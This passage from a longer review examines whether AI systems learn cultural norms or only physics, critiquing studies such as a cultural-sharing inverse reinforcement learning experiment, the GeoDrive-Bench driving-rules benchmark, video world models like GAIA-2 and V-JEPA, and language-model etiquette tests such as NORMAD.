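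All 300 participants lived in the United States; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped a great deal.

Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward function to each group. The data were 2,958 short recordings, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. A small neural network turned 18 numbers, such as the player's position and whether the other player had an onion, into a reward. The researchers also trained one agent on recordings in which players always shared and another on recordings in which they never did. On a scale from 0 for the never-sharing agent to 1 for the always-sharing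 agent, the learned value of the other player having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

The researchers tested whether these rewards carried over to new situations. In six new kitchen layouts, some of which made sharing easier and some harder, the agent trained on Latino players always valued sharing more than the one trained on White players. In a different game, an agent with a regular income could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent, and the agent trained on Latino players donated more often.

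The University of Washington (2025), where most of the team works, announced that the study suggests AI could learn cultural values by observing people. The donation test is weak evidence for this. The researchers translated "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource" by hand and carried over the values of 0.27 and 0.08. The agent with the higher value gave more away, which was to be expected. No people played the donation game, and Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that comparing their agents with human players could show that the agents are culturally misaligned.

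Identical physics removes the main confound in the motorway study, but the two groups still differed in gender balance. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino group and 22 per cent of the White group, and men shared more than women. According to an appendix, the effect of gender was twice as large as that of cultural group. Depending on how the appendix is read, the imbalance could account for between a quarter and a half of the raw gap between the groups. The gap remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But they trained the agents on the raw recordings, so part of what the "Latino" agent learned may be how men play.

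The later rounds are more informative about norms. In the second round, participants moved to the worse kitchen, and a randomly chosen half of them received onions from the program. When participants returned to the first kitchen, those who had received help shared far more than before, while the others shared about as much as before. Unlike ordinary street recordings, this experiment changed what people had reason to expect. The result fits Bicchieri's account of norms, although simple gratitude would also explain it. The agents trained only on the first round and had no input for how the other player had behaved earlier, so they learned a fixed tendency to share rather than one that depends on how others behave.

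### What a small data requirement shows

If a model adapts to a new country with very little data, most of what it learned elsewhere still works there, and a few adjustable numbers can express much of the rest. That is useful to engineers, but the amount of data needed does not show why the countries differ. In region B, where 30 per cent of drivers stop, estimating that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 84 encounters, whether the other drivers carry on out of habit or because the road is icy. If one country's dataset recorded speeds in miles per hour and another's in kilometres per hour, a single conversion factor would correct the difference, and a few seconds of driving would be enough to estimate it.

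The same caution applies to the British company Wayve's figures for how much local data its driving system needs. A large data requirement also doesn't rule out a norm. For instance, a model might need many examples to learn all the uses of the horn in India.

Lu and colleagues' method would benefit from a control within one country. Researchers could keep the archetype frozen and refit the twelve weights to existing recordings of congested German motorways. If the new weights resembled the Chinese ones, the weights would mostly reflect congestion. If the new weights stayed close to 1, slow traffic alone could not explain why the Chinese weights had moved.

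## Showing a model similar scenes under different countries' rules

Recordings from two countries are hard to compare because roads, traffic and vehicles differ as well as drivers. Researchers can instead keep the scene as similar as possible and ask a model what the driver should do. Suppose two photographs show similar junctions with a red light, one in Tokyo and the other in Chicago. If the correct action differs between the two, a model that has learned only physics can't be right both times, because it would give the same answer to both.

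A model can be right both times only if it identifies the country, has learned its rule and applies that rule to the scene. A wrong answer can come from a failure at any of these steps. Even correct answers don't prove that the model has learned a cultural norm, because codified rules and conventions also change at borders.

### Six countries and 5,053 questions

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) is a test of this kind for vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes from China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each question is about what the scene contains (perception), what will happen next (prediction), what the driver should do (planning) or a rule of the country shown, which the picture may not show (region). No question names the country, so the model has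 to infer it from signs, number plates, vehicles and road markings.

One of the 13 kinds of situation is turning at a red light. A question based on it could show a car waiting on red to make the turn that doesn't cross oncoming traffic, with nobody crossing and no sign about turning. The options could include waiting for green, or giving way and then turning if the road is clear. According to the scenario list, drivers should wait in Britain, Japan and Singapore but may turn in China and in many American states. The list also gives waiting as the rule for India, but the accompanying handbook generally allows left turns on red, so some of the Indian answers may be wrong. The answer can also vary within a country. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that San Francisco allows a right turn on red but New York City does not.

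A large vision-language model wrote about 17,000 candidate questions from the images and a handbook of each country's traffic rules. A model then swapped in the corresponding rule from each of the other five countries, keeping the scene and question the same. Ma and colleagues kept a question only if at least one swap changed the correct answer. About 5,900 questions passed this filter and some basic quality checks. Claude then checked all of them, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. Claude had agreed with human experts on 91 per cent of a sample.

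The filter removes questions that can be answered from physics or common sense in every country, but some of the remaining questions are not about behaviour. One region question asks what the number plates of ordinary private cars look like in the country shown. It passes the filter because the answer is blue with white characters in China and white with green characters in Japan. But plate colour doesn't affect how people drive, so knowing it helps a model recognise the country but not predict how people drive there.

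### What happened when the models received the rule

Ma and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. When the models had to answer immediately, their overall accuracy ranged from 42.2 to 61.0 per cent. Accuracy varied much more between countries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0 per cent of the American perception questions correctly, but only 16.4 per cent of the Japanese ones.

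Guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent. Five of the seven models scored lower than that on Japanese perception, which suggests that they were applying a rule from elsewhere. The Japanese stop sign, for instance, is an inverted red triangle, a shape that means "give way" in Britain and many other countries. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B received the relevant rule along with the picture, its score on these questions rose to 82.4 per cent. It could evidently recognise enough of the scene to answer, but had not connected the scene with the Japanese rule.

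The Japanese perception questions have a large effect on the totals. Judging from the published percentages, there are 495 of them, about a tenth of the benchmark, and many of the Japanese questions are about road signs. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B the rules raised its overall accuracy from 57.9 to 70.3 per cent, and just over half of that gain came from Japanese perception. Accuracy on all other questions rose from about 62 to 69 per cent. Misunderstanding a few signs could therefore account for much of what looks like a general lack of local knowledge.

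The table shows how three of the models performed when given different information. The figures for an irrelevant rule and for the full handbook are calculated from the results for each task.

| What the model received | Gemma3-12B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, immediate answer | 60.1% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Image, step-by-step reasoning | 58.5% | 57.4% | 50.5% |
| Image and the relevant rule | 72.2% | 77.2% | 77.7% |
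| Image and an irrelevant rule | 57.3% | 57.0% | 57.8% |
| Image and the full handbook | 73.3% | 77.3% | 61.5% |
| No image, immediate answer | 45.5% | 48.5% | 47.2% |
| No image, but the relevant rule | 66.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |

All three models became less accurate when prompted to reason step by step, first guessing the country, then recalling its rule and describing the scene before answering. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on British planning questions fell from 63.1 to 35.8 per cent. More reasoning can't supply a rule that the model hasn't learned, and a wrong guess about the country can cause errors in the later steps.

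The irrelevant rule came from another section of the same country's handbook, such as a rule about tolls for a question about traffic lights. Accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower than with the relevant rule, and Ma and colleagues conclude that models accept the rules they are given without checking them against the scene. But models scored about the same with an irrelevant rule as with no rule, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher with one when it answered step by step. A model that ignored the irrelevant rule would do about as well. A better test would pair an American scene with the Japanese rule on the same subject and see whether the model follows it. The filter had already matched these rules, but the researchers did not run this test.

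Qwen3-VL-8B scored 16 points lower with the full handbook than with the single rule, but the other two models in the table scored slightly higher. The paper's claim that models struggle to find the right rule in a full handbook is therefore true of only one of the three.

All three models did better with the rule and no picture than with the picture and no rule. One reason is that the questions were written from the handbook, so the relevant passage may nearly state the answer. Even with neither, the models scored 45 to 49 per cent, far above guessing. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to cautious answers, such as slowing down or giving way, which are often correct whatever the scene. A score of 60 per cent on this benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of local knowledge than it appears.

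### Recognising a country and applying its rule

To find out why models failed, Ma and colleagues sorted about 500 wrong answers by hand into four categories: misreading the image, mistaking the country, lacking the local rule and reasoning badly. The sampled answers came from InternVL3-8B and a retrained version of it, both reasoning step by step. Lacking the local rule accounted for 84 per cent of InternVL3-8B's sampled errors in Japan and 77 per cent in India.

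In one example, the model had to identify the sign that warns drivers of a school. It recognised Britain from the street layout, India from the auto-rickshaws and China from the number plates, but chose a yellow diamond for all three, which none of them uses for schools. The model had information about the country but did not use it to select the right rule.

The percentages make the categories look more distinct than they are. In another example, from Singapore, the model's written reasoning identified the location only as a "likely Asian country", yet the paper counts this as correct recognition. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer.

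A simple control would be to name the country without giving the rule. A sharp rise in accuracy would mean the model had learned the rule but failed to recognise the country, while little change would mean it had not learned the rule or could not apply it. Ma and colleagues don't report this comparison. Researchers could also test recognition separately. Epoch AI's page on *GeoBench* describes such a test, run by an outside team, in which models name the country and coordinates where a photograph was taken. Running it on the same driving scenes would show how many wrong answers came from misidentifying the country.

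### Moving the rules into the model

Since the handbook helped, Ma and colleagues tried to train its contents into the model so that it would no longer need the text. Their method, DriveOPD, uses two copies of one model. The teacher sees the image, the question and the country's handbook, with the country's name replaced by "this country". The student sees only the image and the question. The student writes an answer, and training then moves its probability for each next word towards the teacher's:

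$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,q,H_c,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x,q,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question, $H_c$ the handbook and $y$ the student's answer, which is $T$ words or word fragments long. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Training changes the student's parameters $\theta$ and leaves the teacher's at their original values $\theta_0$. Because the student has no handbook, it can match the teacher only by linking the image and question to the relevant information in the handbook.

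After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy without any rule rose from 57.9 to 75.7 per cent, and InternVL3-8B's rose from 61.0 to 77.3. Accuracy also differed less between countries. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the standard deviation across the six countries fell from 12.0 to 4.5 percentage points.

But the students trained on all 5,053 questions in the benchmark, and the researchers then tested them on the same questions. Ma and colleagues correctly point out that the benchmark's answer key was never part of the training. However, the students learned to copy the teacher's answers, which were often correct because the teacher had the handbook from which the questions were written.

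The results therefore can't show whether a student learned a country's rules or the answers to these questions. Some questions also appear with the same wording and options for several pictures, so even a random split would put near-copies of test questions in the training data. A fairer split would leave whole subjects, such as turning on red, out of training and test the student only on those.

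The images create another problem, because each country's scenes come from a single, separate dataset. A student could learn to choose rules by a local cue, such as the look of a particular camera, and then fail on Japanese streets filmed with different equipment.

The gains were also uneven. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the Japanese perception questions rose from 16.4 to 97.2 per cent, which accounts for about 45 per cent of all its additional correct answers. On the Japanese region questions, which are meant to test whether a model has learned a country's rules, its accuracy rose only from 26.7 to 28.1 per cent, barely better than guessing. Even after training on the same questions, the model had not learned most of the Japanese rules they covered. InternVL3-8B improved more on these questions, from 27.1 to 48.6 per cent.

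Researchers can also use rewards to teach a model rules. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) turned parts of the Highway Code into logical rules about speed, following distance and priority, then rewarded a driving model for obeying them and penalised it for departing from an expert driver's actions. The model became better at both following the rules and predicting the expert's actions. Because the study used only British rules, it can't show whether a model would switch rules when the country changes.

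### Written rules and newer models

GeoDrive-Bench mostly tests codified rules, and its filter probably removes some of the most interesting norms. According to its scenario list, drivers in all six countries must give way to pedestrians at a crossing without signals, but Japanese drivers usually comply while compliance in India is weak. A question about whether the driver should stop would have the same answer under every country's law, so the filter should discard it, even though drivers behave very differently. The benchmark also marks answers by the rule rather than by what people do. A model that expected people in Strasbourg who arrive on red to cross would usually be right about their behaviour but wrong about the law.

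The multiple-choice format is another limit, since drivers don't choose from four listed options. *NoRA* (2026) instead has models propose actions for a person in a first-person video and justify them from what is visible. The 12 systems it tested often found a plausible action but had trouble finding all the reasonable ones and linking them to the right reasons.

Ma and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini because they could not inspect or retrain them. The best evidence on closed models comes from *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on traffic rules from five countries in simulated scenes. The models' accuracy fell as the questions became more complex, most of all when two rules conflicted. Human drivers scored above 98 per cent on a sample. Closed models also did best in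 *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on driving knowledge from 15 countries. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.58, and none of the 13 open models scored above 0.45. *DriveCombo* tests each country separately and does not check whether a model changes its answer when a similar scene moves to another country.

Telling the model where it is makes the task easier, and a car with satellite navigation would normally have that information. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the location, the driver's plan, a description of anything unexpected and passages from the local driving handbook. In one example, a driver in New York plans to turn right on red and hears someone honk. GPT-4 finds the relevant rule and advises against the turn. In another, a driver in the left lane of a German motorway keeps hearing honks from behind, and GPT-4 advises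 moving right.

Li and colleagues also used this advice to correct a planner tuned on Singapore data and tested in Boston. Its average path error fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and its collision rate from 0.58 to 0.56 per cent. These differences are too small to show that local rules helped. An average over all driving could also hide a benefit at the few moments when the two cities' rules differ.

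Handbooks seldom explain informal signals such as a flash of the headlights. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, treats it as an open question whether adapting a model through instructions carries over to real driving, especially when local norms are rare in the training data.

### Informal norms in pictures and video

Some tests outside driving do concern informal norms. In *NormViz*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) made 3,272 pairs of images for 16 countries. The images in each pair differ only in a detail that matters to a local norm. In a Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with either three or four fish. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. The model is told the country and must classify each image as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only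 if both answers are right, so random guessing would succeed on about 11 per cent of pairs.

Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3 per cent of pairs right and GPT-5.2 got 22.7. The prompt named the country, so failure to recognise it can't explain these scores. When a written description replaced each image, the scores rose to 40.8 and 45.3 per cent, so the models had some trouble getting the relevant detail from the pictures. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is the larger obstacle, because the models still failed on more than half of the pairs when they were given that detail in writing.

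The correct labels in this test come from people in each country, who judged the images without seeing the intended answer. These labels are closer to Bicchieri's normative expectations than a traffic handbook is, but they still record what people approve of, not how they act. Pictures of such behaviour are rare, so the researchers had to generate or edit most of the images, and only 7.2 per cent of the pairs use images retrieved from existing collections.

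*EgoNormia* (2025) has models judge from first-person video what the person filming should do next and why. Models did worse than people, mainly because they misjudged which norms applied or which mattered more. All the clips come from one collection, Ego4D, and the test does not compare how the same scene would be judged in different countries. *VideoNorms* (2025) covers two cultures and has models judge whether people in a video are following or breaking a norm.

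Recognising a breach is also easier to test than avoiding one. *NormAct* (2026) gives a model an ordinary task and checks whether its plan respects a social norm that the task doesn't mention. A driving model must likewise follow local custom when giving way at the kerb, without being asked what that custom is.

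## Whether video and predictive world models learn physics, social behaviour or appearances

A model that predicts braking correctly but gets local customs wrong may have learned only physics, or it may have learned only how braking cars usually look on film. In the second case, its predictions might go wrong on an icy road. Researchers have tested video models on physics much more often than on social behaviour, and their tests show how hard it is to tell whether a model has learned a physical law or a familiar pattern.

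### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them two similar scenes, one of which contains something impossible. If the infants look longer at the impossible scene, the psychologists infer that they expected something else. This violation-of-expectation test also works on models that predict video. In one pair of videos, a ball rolls behind a screen and reappears in only one of them.

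Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran the test on V-JEPA, a model developed at Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA learns by predicting a list of numbers that summarises the hidden parts of ordinary videos, rather than their pixels. In the test, it predicts the list for the next few frames. The surprise score is the size of the prediction error, as in Jaiswal's comparison of cities. The model is right about a pair if the impossible video has the higher score, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

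V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did barely better than untrained networks. These are best-case figures, because Garrido and colleagues chose the length of preceding video that gave each model its highest score. A smaller version of V-JEPA did well at spotting objects that vanished or lacked support, but on GRASP it was not significantly better than untrained networks at spotting impossible collisions or solid objects passing through each other. Those are the violations that matter most on a road. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model's limited frame rate caused these failures.

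*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that models can solve part of many benchmarks from superficial appearance or generic motion alone. Researchers built IntPhys 2, the successor to IntPhys, with more tightly controlled videos to prevent this.

A high surprise score shows only that the model predicted something else. A car driving on the left would score high with a model trained on German roads, although it breaks no physical law, and a pedestrian crossing on red might score high with a model trained in Nagoya. The test is about physics only because researchers pick events that are impossible everywhere. If they picked events that are common in one country and unusual in another, the same procedure could test whether a model has learned norms.

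### Good predictions without the law

A model that has learned a physical law should be able to apply it outside the range of its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* with video generators trained on simulated balls. A model trained on 3 million clips of a ball moving at constant speed had an average speed error of 0.012 on new clips from the same range of sizes and speeds, close to the measurement error of 0.010 found on correct videos. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reduced it.

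The models seemed to copy the closest example from their training. A model trained only on clips of fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball turn back partway. When an object's features matched different training examples, colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and shape, so a model trained on red balls and blue squares might turn a red square into a ball. These were small models of a very simple world, but if large driving models copy examples in the same way, the colours of a street could affect how they show people behaving.

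Even near-perfect predictions don't show that a model has found the law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this force in terms of the two masses and the distance between them:

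$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Next, they used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's answers on each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

The five formulas show that the model could predict orbits without having learned gravity in a form it could apply to a new task. They don't prove that it had learned five laws, because a formula search can return almost any formula when it has to fit poor answers.

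The model's design also matters. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, with nothing to indicate which labels were neighbours. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They then varied how much of the past the model could use. With a long history, the model fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler described planetary motion. When it could use only the immediate past, its internal activity represented Newton's forces.

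A driving model could likewise predict a slowing car's motion by extrapolating from its falling speed, without representing its brakes or tyres. It would predict the stopping point well on dry roads like those in its training data.

### Video generators in 2026

The newest video generators still don't follow instructions about physics. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten of them a first frame and a prompt stating the gravity, friction and starting speed. They estimated the gravity in a generated video by rerunning a simulation of the scene with different values until the objects moved as they did in the video. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest error on gravity, but when the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², the motion in its video matched 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than the Earth's 9.8. For all ten generators, the gravity in the videos was almost unrelated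 to the gravity in the prompts.

Li and colleagues also used pairs of scenes in which a small change leads to a different outcome. For instance, a fast-moving book tips a can onto a shelf, but a slower one leaves the can on the table. The best generator got both outcomes right in 42 per cent of the pairs that could be judged, even though its prompts described the outcomes.

The Moon result matters little for driving. Nearly all filmed video comes from Earth, so gravity hardly varies in the training data. Friction matters more because it varies on ordinary roads. In the earlier example, ice nearly doubled the stopping distance, from 22.5 to 43.3 metres. The generators' errors on friction were more than ten times those the same method gives for correct videos, so a generator prompted to show an icy road might well show cars stopping as if the road were dry. Further training on 72,000 simulated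 videos reduced the errors, even for kinds of interaction absent from the new data, so a shortage of suitable examples probably explains part of the problem.

Good-looking video can still contain such errors. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) compared videos from eight generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, with simulations of falling and colliding objects. The generators whose frames looked most like the simulation tended to have the largest errors in the objects' paths (correlation 0.89). One reason is that an object that barely moves leaves most of the picture unchanged. In the tests by Li and colleagues, repeating the first frame scored better on standard measures of visual similarity than any of the ten generators did.

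Faulty tests can also make generators look worse or better than they are. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark that compares generated videos with recordings of 66 real experiments. They rewrote prompts that were wrong or unclear and removed irrelevant movement from the recordings. These corrections and a new scoring method moved the generator Wan 2.2 from first place to third among the six tested.

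A generator may hold more physical information than its videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell possible from impossible videos using the internal activity of three generators. Probes on the best generator were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a version of V-JEPA's successor. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input did no better than chance, so the information came from the generators' own processing. Unlike V-JEPA's surprise test, this method needs labelled examples of impossible events, and the information a probe detects may have no effect on the generator's output.

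Two other studies looked for specific quantities in the models' internal activity, then altered that activity to see the effect. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, could read speed, momentum and gravity from three generators, and could reverse the direction of a rolling ball by altering the activity. Jain and Wu could easily read position in the version of Wan 2.2 they examined, and erasing it increased the model's error far more than erasing comparable amounts of other information. They could hardly read velocity, although Kneifl and colleagues read speed accurately from a larger model in the same family. These experiments are evidence that generators encode position and direction, but not yet that they encode gravity or friction.

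### What a country label can change

World models for driving are video generators with extra controls. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the British company Wayve trained on about 25 million two-second clips from Britain, the United States and Germany. Engineers can specify the country, weather, time of day, speed limit, lanes, pedestrian crossings and traffic lights. They can also set the speed and steering of the car carrying the cameras, and use three-dimensional boxes to set where other road users are at each moment.

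Suppose an engineer changes the country from Britain to Germany. The generated street may now have German signs and number plates, but this does not show that the drivers behave like Germans. Let $c$ be the country, $r$ the road layout, $m$ the movements of other road users and $a$ the appearance of the scene. If the engineer supplies only the country and the layout, the model has to produce both movement and appearance:

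$$p(m, a \mid c, r) = p(m \mid c, r)\; p(a \mid m, c, r)$$

Any knowledge of local norms is in the first factor on the right. If the engineer also supplies the boxes, $m$ is fixed and only the second factor is left. A driver whose box stops at the crossing will stop there under either label.

| What the engineer supplies | What the model produces | What a new country label could change |
|---|---|---|
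| Country, layout and everyone's positions throughout | Appearance | Appearance only |
| Country, layout and everyone's starting positions | Appearance and later movements | Appearance and people's choices |
| Country alone | The whole scene | Appearance, people's choices, roads and traffic |

Only the second row allows a fair test of norms. In the third row, drivers might give way more often in one country because the model generated quieter streets there. The model would also put traffic on the other side of the road when the label changed from Britain to Germany, but that is a convention rather than a cultural norm.

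GAIA-2 had some chance to learn how people in each country move. During training, Russell and colleagues randomly left out each input 80 per cent of the time, and all inputs together 10 per cent of the time. If the boxes count as one input, about 14 per cent of the training examples ($0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8$) gave the country without any boxes, so the model had to work out the movements itself. The researchers say that inputs such as country let the model learn how features of a scene affect behaviour, but they don't report a test of this.

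Researchers could run such a test with about a second of opening footage in which a pedestrian waits at a crossing and a car approaches from 40 metres away. They would generate 100 continuations with each country label, without specifying any later positions for the pedestrian or the car, and count how often the driver gives way. The rate for each country would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. If the model has learned the local norms, the rates should differ by about as much as they do on comparable real streets, while the stopping distances stay the same. Germany and the United States would make the best pair because both drive on the right. The street should look as if it could be in either country, so that the picture doesn't contradict the label. The approaching car must not be the one carrying the cameras, because GAIA-2 takes that car's speed as an input.

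Nobody appears to have published this measurement for GAIA-2, its successor GAIA-3 or the Waymo World Model. Russell and colleagues measured how closely GAIA-2's videos resemble real ones, how consistent the motion is, and whether road users appear in the positions specified by the boxes. The last measure tests whether the model follows instructions about behaviour rather than whether it predicts behaviour. In one suggestive example from the paper, the researchers steered the car into oncoming traffic and the oncoming car swerved to avoid it. This looks like a response to another driver, but it isn't evidence of a cultural norm, because people everywhere try to avoid head-on crashes.

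Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025 to evaluate its driving system (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). According to EVMagz, it has 15 billion parameters and about ten times as much training data as GAIA-2. *World Models & End-to-End Approaches in Autonomous Driving*, a set of notes from outside the company, lists nine countries in the data and describes a mode where engineers change the car's path while the rest of the scene stays the same. In that mode, another driver who stopped for the car in the original recording will stop again, even if the car is no longer there.

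Waymo's simulators also separate the look of a scene from the people in it. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes text prompts for weather and time of day, with a separate input for other road users and traffic lights. Waymo says its World Model can check whether its car could safely have driven on when it gave way. The answer depends on how the other person would have reacted, which may vary by place. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on whether simulated people react as real ones do.

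### Realistic looks and realistic behaviour

*Full-Spectrum Evaluations of Driving World Models in Real World*, by Liang, Kong and colleagues, describes WorldLens, a 2026 benchmark that tests driving world models on visual quality, three-dimensional structure, response to driving actions, usefulness for other tasks and human judgements. No model did well on everything, and Liang and colleagues conclude that a model that looks realistic does not necessarily behave realistically. Some models generated convincing videos, but their scenes had unstable geometry when reconstructed in three dimensions or did not support safe planning. Models with more stable geometry sometimes lost visual detail.

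Their measures of behaviour cover safety and physical plausibility but not local habits. If a model shows every driver in region B stopping for pedestrians when only 30 per cent do, the video could look safe and plausible and still be wrong about region B. A planner trained in this simulation might learn to overestimate how courteous real drivers are.

### Built apart or learned together

In their position paper on world models, Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness in social prediction to how the field developed. Researchers who model the physical world often leave people out or treat them as simple reacting objects. Those who model social behaviour usually work in settings with little physics, such as strategic games, simplified worlds that test whether a program can infer what others believe, or conversations between characters run by language models. Zhang and colleagues want future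 models to predict physical events and social behaviour together, because each affects the other. For example, stressed drivers change the flow of traffic, and the physical setting limits what people can do.

The paper lists several reasons why modelling physical and mental states together is difficult. Physical states can be measured, but beliefs and intentions are subjective and hard to represent. Few datasets record both, and researchers have no good way to evaluate a combined model. The paper's argument rests on a survey of existing work, not on an experiment comparing combined and separate models.

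Large video models might nevertheless learn both without any special design. The generators that Esmati and Kneifl and their colleagues studied contained information about physical quantities, although nobody had trained them to represent it. Information about social behaviour could emerge in the same way. The Decoder reported that GAIA-1, Wayve's first model of this kind, could predict several futures from the same footage, including different behaviour by pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming traffic. Its developers expected it to improve with more data and computing power.

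Waymo makes a related case for building its World Model on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a huge variety of videos. Waymo says this training lets the model simulate things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. These examples show that the model can generate the appearance of unrecorded things, but not that it can simulate how people give way in a city where Waymo has never driven.

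Short training clips could also be an obstacle. GAIA-2's clips last two seconds, but a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 3.5 seconds to stop from 10 m/s. Japanese participants in the virtual-reality study waited a median of 12.7 seconds before crossing. A model can generate longer videos one short stretch at a time, but few of its training clips would show both the start and the outcome of such an encounter.

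If large generators copy the closest training example, as Kang and colleagues' small ones did, this would harm their predictions of norms less than their predictions of physics. A local norm has no underlying equation that extends to new conditions, so a model can reasonably predict it by copying what drivers did on the most similar street. Copying fails when two streets look alike but their drivers behave differently, or when the model matches streets by a local cue such as the colour of the signs.

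## What language models show about norms learned from text

Text often states outright what people expect of one another, which recordings of movement leave out. Guidebooks explain how a guest should behave, and people complain online about each other's manners. Language models train on such text, so they almost certainly hold some information about norms. It is less clear which country's norms they apply when nobody names a country, and whether they switch correctly when somebody does.

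### Judging etiquette

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The norms came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and GPT-4 wrote the stories. The model must say whether a character's action was socially acceptable, answering yes, no or neutral. In one story, Michael clears his plate at a friend's dinner party to show that he enjoyed the meal. In Egypt the answer is no, because guests there should leave a little food.

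The stories don't mention a country. The researchers supplied one of three hints: the rule itself, the country and a general value such as respect for the host's effort, or only the country.

| Hint | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | 82% (GPT-4: 88%) | 96% |
| Country and general value | 59 to 63% | 92% |
| Country only | 51 to 56% | Not tested |

GPT-4 may have had an advantage on stories it had written, so 82 per cent is the safer figure for the first row. The human figures come from small groups of graduate students. In the second row, the students judged only stories about their own countries (India, China and South Korea), while the models judged stories about all 75. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, but a newer one, GPT-5.2, still got fewer than half of the pairs right in the NormViz test described earlier, even when working from written descriptions.

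Much of the gap in the first row comes from the neutral stories. When given the rule, five of the better models averaged 94 per cent on acceptable acts, 85 per cent on breaches and 42 per cent on neutral stories. In one neutral story for Mexico, Alex offers to share a meal with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the rule given is about complimenting the food. The expected answer is "neutral" because the rule doesn't apply, but many people would reasonably answer that sharing was acceptable.

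When only the country was named, the same models correctly labelled 75 per cent of the acceptable acts but only 43 per cent of the breaches. A model that tends to label any act acceptable would produce this pattern even if it had learned little about any country. The best models also did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones. Most models did especially badly on gifts, where the norms can specify number, colour and presentation.

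When models write norms themselves, they tend to produce ones that hold almost everywhere. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and people from four countries the plots of films made in those countries and asked what social norms the stories involved. Other people from the same countries rated the model's norms about as accurate as the human ones, but less specific to the culture. Telling the model to answer as someone from the film's country made no significant difference, perhaps because the plot already revealed the country.

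*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) similarly found that the models' answers about values in different countries were close together and near the middle of almost every scale. This resembles the driving model that cannot tell regions A and B apart and predicts that 55 per cent of drivers stop in both. But the language models were given the country, so they must have lacked the local information or failed to apply it.

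### Changing the language of the question

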